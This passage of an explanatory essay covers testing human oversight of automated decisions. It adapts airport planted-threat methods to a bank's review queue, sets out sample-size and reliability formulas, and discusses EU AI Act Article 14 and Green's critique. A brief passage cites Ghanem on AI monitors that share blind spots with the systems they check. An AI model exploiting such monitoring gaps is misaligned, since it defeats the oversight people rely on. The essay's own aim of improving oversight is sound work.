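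About one planted image in six had the revealing angle. The researchers estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%, a small difference. A larger problem was that the software often placed threats in simple bags or trays of loose items, where they were easier to find, while a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the catch rate dropped by about ten percentage points.

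Planted images therefore probably make screeners look better than they are. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than for planted images. The researchers warn against assuming that someone who finds 90% of planted threats would find 90% of real ones. The catch rate for planted images is more useful for comparing screeners, or for seeing whether performance has changed.

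Frequent tests can also lead screeners to dismiss real threats. A screener who reports something suspicious and learns that it wasn't a test may assume the bag is safe when it still contains a real threat. Buser and colleagues recommend covert tests partly because these tests remind screeners that a threat can be real even when the system reports no test.

The bank could borrow most of this. It could take its own past harmful decisions, change the names and details, and insert them into the queue at irregular times. To check that the cases look real, it could ask a few employees who aren't reviewers to pick out the planted ones. If they do better than chance, reviewers may be able to as well. The software must also remove each planted case after the reviewer's decision, so that a miss harms nobody.

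A decision that the bank plants in the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. To test the detector too, the bank can plant the decision among the original 100,000, just as a covert test covers the whole checkpoint. If the detector catches 90% of such cases and the reviewers catch 80% of those it flags, the bank should expect the two together to stop 72%.

The planted cases should also include mistakes of the kind that this particular software makes. Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring this:

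ρ = miss rate on the system's own failures / miss rate on failures from an independent source

Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the bad decisions that the bank's staff invented but 60% of those that the software made. Then the ratio ρ is 3, and a test with only invented cases would show a catch rate of 80%, although reviewers catch only 40% of the software's mistakes. A ratio of 1 would mean that the software's mistakes are no harder to spot than the invented ones. Ghanem is mainly concerned with AI models that check each other's work and may miss the same mistakes, but notes that people also lose their independence if they read the machine's verdict before forming a view. The bank could reduce this risk by asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the software's reasons.

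### How many planted cases are enough

A catch rate from a small test can be badly wrong by chance. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted failures, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

To choose a sample size, let c be the catch rate the bank expects and e the margin of error it will accept. For 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / e²

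With c at 0.9 and e at 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 cases. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points would take about 865 cases. If the bank has no estimate of c, it should use 0.5, which gives the largest sample for a given margin. For a margin of five points, that is 385 cases.

The bank could plant 30 cases a day in its queue of 1,009. They would take an hour of review time and raise the share of bad cases from 0.9% to almost 4%, near the top of the range that airports use. The bank would have its 139 cases within five working days.

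A perfect score needs a different calculation, because the formula gives a margin of zero when c is 1. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 60 independent cases is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which is 5% when m is about 0.049. So if reviewers catch all 60, the bank can say with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below about 5%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases with no misses.

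These figures account only for random sampling error. They don't correct for planted cases being easier than real ones, and they are valid only if the cases are independent. If the bank makes 139 cases by changing the names in five old ones, it has tested its reviewers on little more than five problems.

They also apply to the team as a whole, and a single team figure can hide one reviewer who approves everything. To measure ten reviewers separately with the same precision, the bank would need 1,390 cases, or about nine weeks at 30 cases each working day.

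Airports want to know which screeners need more training, so they look at a statistic called reliability. This is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, with chance accounting for the rest. Psychologists usually ask for at least 0.7 for a rough comparison, and for 0.8 or preferably 0.9 when a score has consequences for someone's job. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

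kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes almost four times as many cases. The formula fitted the airport's data well. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7 in the early years, while reaching 0.9 took an average of 481 images over the whole period. Since the average screener saw 345 planted images per half-year, the airport could roughly identify weak screeners but would often have lacked the evidence to penalise anyone.

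Reliability fell as the catch rate rose, because scores hardly differ when nearly everyone does well. In the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90%. An older paper, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), recommended pooling results over time and keeping a large library of representative items.

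The bank should also plant some harmless cases, because a reviewer who stops every decision would have a perfect catch rate. Projection onto real bags can't measure false alarms properly because screeners also stop bags for large bottles of liquid or for laptops that passengers should have taken out, and the airport's records didn't separate these stops from mistaken reports of a threat. With planted harmless cases, the bank could tell whether a change in training had made reviewers better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones or had only made them stop more decisions.

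### Why approval rates and logs are not enough

Most organisations already know how many cases their reviewers approve, so they may be tempted to use that figure. In the bank's queue, it reveals almost nothing. Compare two teams, each of which reviews the same 1,009 cases:

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions stopped, out of 9 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Harmless decisions stopped, out of 1,000 | 10 | 16 |
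| Approval rate | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The careful team stops almost six times as many harmful decisions, but the approval rates are the same. The share of correct decisions also does little to distinguish the teams, since a reviewer who approved all 1,009 cases without reading them would be right 99.1% of the time.

Setting a target for the approval rate would make things worse. If a manager decided that 98.3% was suspiciously high and told both teams to stop 5% of cases, each team could comply by stopping about 33 more harmless decisions.

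A review log records who approved a case, when, and for what stated reason. It can expose a review that can't have happened. If someone approved 1,009 cases in half an hour, they spent an average of less than two seconds on each. But spending longer on a case doesn't prove that the person understood it, as with the IT professionals who examined the Google certificate. Stated reasons are also weak evidence, as shown by the hospital doctors who picked meaningless ones.

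A log records a missed bad case and a correct approval in the same way. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which cases were bad, either because they planted them or because they reinvestigated the cases by a better method. Reinvestigating a random sample of approvals would work in principle, but the careful team leaves fewer than two harmful decisions among about 990 approved ones, so the bank would have to reinvestigate hundreds of cases to find one.

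Logs are still useful to the bank for tracing how a harmful decision got through once somebody has found it, and a sudden drop in logged review time may mean that the queue has grown too long.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer either builds them in or specifies what the organisation using the system should do.

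The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

This is a reasonable list of what reviewers need, and the power to override matters because reviewers can't prevent harm without it. But the article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. The bank could train its reviewers about automation bias, give them an override button and still let 8.7 of ten harmful decisions through. Awareness alone may do little, since urging people to be attentive didn't help in the vigilance experiments. A stop button helps mainly with failures that affect many decisions,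 and only after somebody notices them.

Oversight with a 14% catch rate arguably isn't "effective", so the law already seems to require better. But the article doesn't specify how effective oversight must be or how a regulator would check. Technical standards could settle this later.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the article also bars an organisation from acting on the match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

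Here both people must agree before anyone acts, whereas in double reading of mammograms either reader can call a patient back. The second person therefore reduces wrongful identifications but also rejects some correct ones. If each person would confirm 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones, and their errors were unrelated, together they would confirm 4% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones. As with double reading, shared errors would make the real benefit smaller.

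Article 14 does not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, including the medical devices and toys that the Act covers. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III includes recruitment, education, law enforcement and assessments of creditworthiness, so it would probably cover the imaginary bank.

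Lawmakers postponed these obligations because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but according to Legal 500, the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if someone significantly changes their design, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore keep using an older system for years without having to meet Article 14.

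### Green's objection and the other purposes of review

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that such rules can do harm. The policies assume that people can oversee the algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they can't. Under such a rule, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and reassure the public that a person checks its decisions. This creates a false sense of security and lets both the agency and the company that sold the algorithm avoid responsibility for the damage.

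Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Radiologists in ordinary work and volunteers who saw the consequences of an AI agent's request caught most of the failures they were shown, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. But the request for evidence is sound, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the failures they were shown, and a policy that a person reviews each case doesn't show whether an agency's reviewers would catch most failures or miss them.

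Even a weak reviewer stops some harmful decisions. With a 14% catch rate, the bank stops 1.3 a day that would otherwise take effect. This is a reason to prefer review to no check at all, but not to a delay or a better detector. It also doesn't answer Green's concern that the agency might have rejected the algorithm if it had known the true catch rate. Public approval is limited too, because it comes before the system is in use and any failures occur, so an agency would need to keep measuring and reporting the catch rate.

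Human review also has purposes that don't depend on catching rare failures unprompted, the most important of which is appeal. Suppose customers appeal 1.4 of the bank's harmful decisions each day, along with 20 correct ones. About one appeal in 15 is justified, compared with one in 112 of the detector's flags. Customers can also supply facts the bank lacks, such as proof that it mistook them for somebody else. With those facts, a reviewer can spot the error much more easily than in a queue.

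People can appeal only if they know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it. A job applicant whom software didn't shortlist may not know that software was involved. The people least able to complain may also suffer most, so a low number of appeals isn't proof that the system works.

Human review can also serve to explain decisions. People who lose a loan or a benefit want to know why, and they can't challenge a reason they haven't been given. A reviewer who can see the data behind a decision may be able to explain it. But reviewers can be right without knowing why, as the security staff often were, so their explanation may be a plausible guess. An organisation that promises explanations should check them against the data the system used, which is a different test from measuring the catch rate.

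A named person can also take responsibility. Ghanem argues that even if software takes over most checking, people must still decide what the system should do, answer for its results and have the authority to stop it. Under current rules, no one can pass that accountability to a machine.

The manager who approved the arrangement is better placed to answer for the misses than the clerk who reviews the cases, since the manager can hire more reviewers, improve the detector or stop using the system. A clerk who has 28 seconds per case didn't choose the detector, set the size of the queue or decide that reviewers could do without the customer's records. Holding the clerk responsible would protect the people who made those decisions, which is close to what Green fears.
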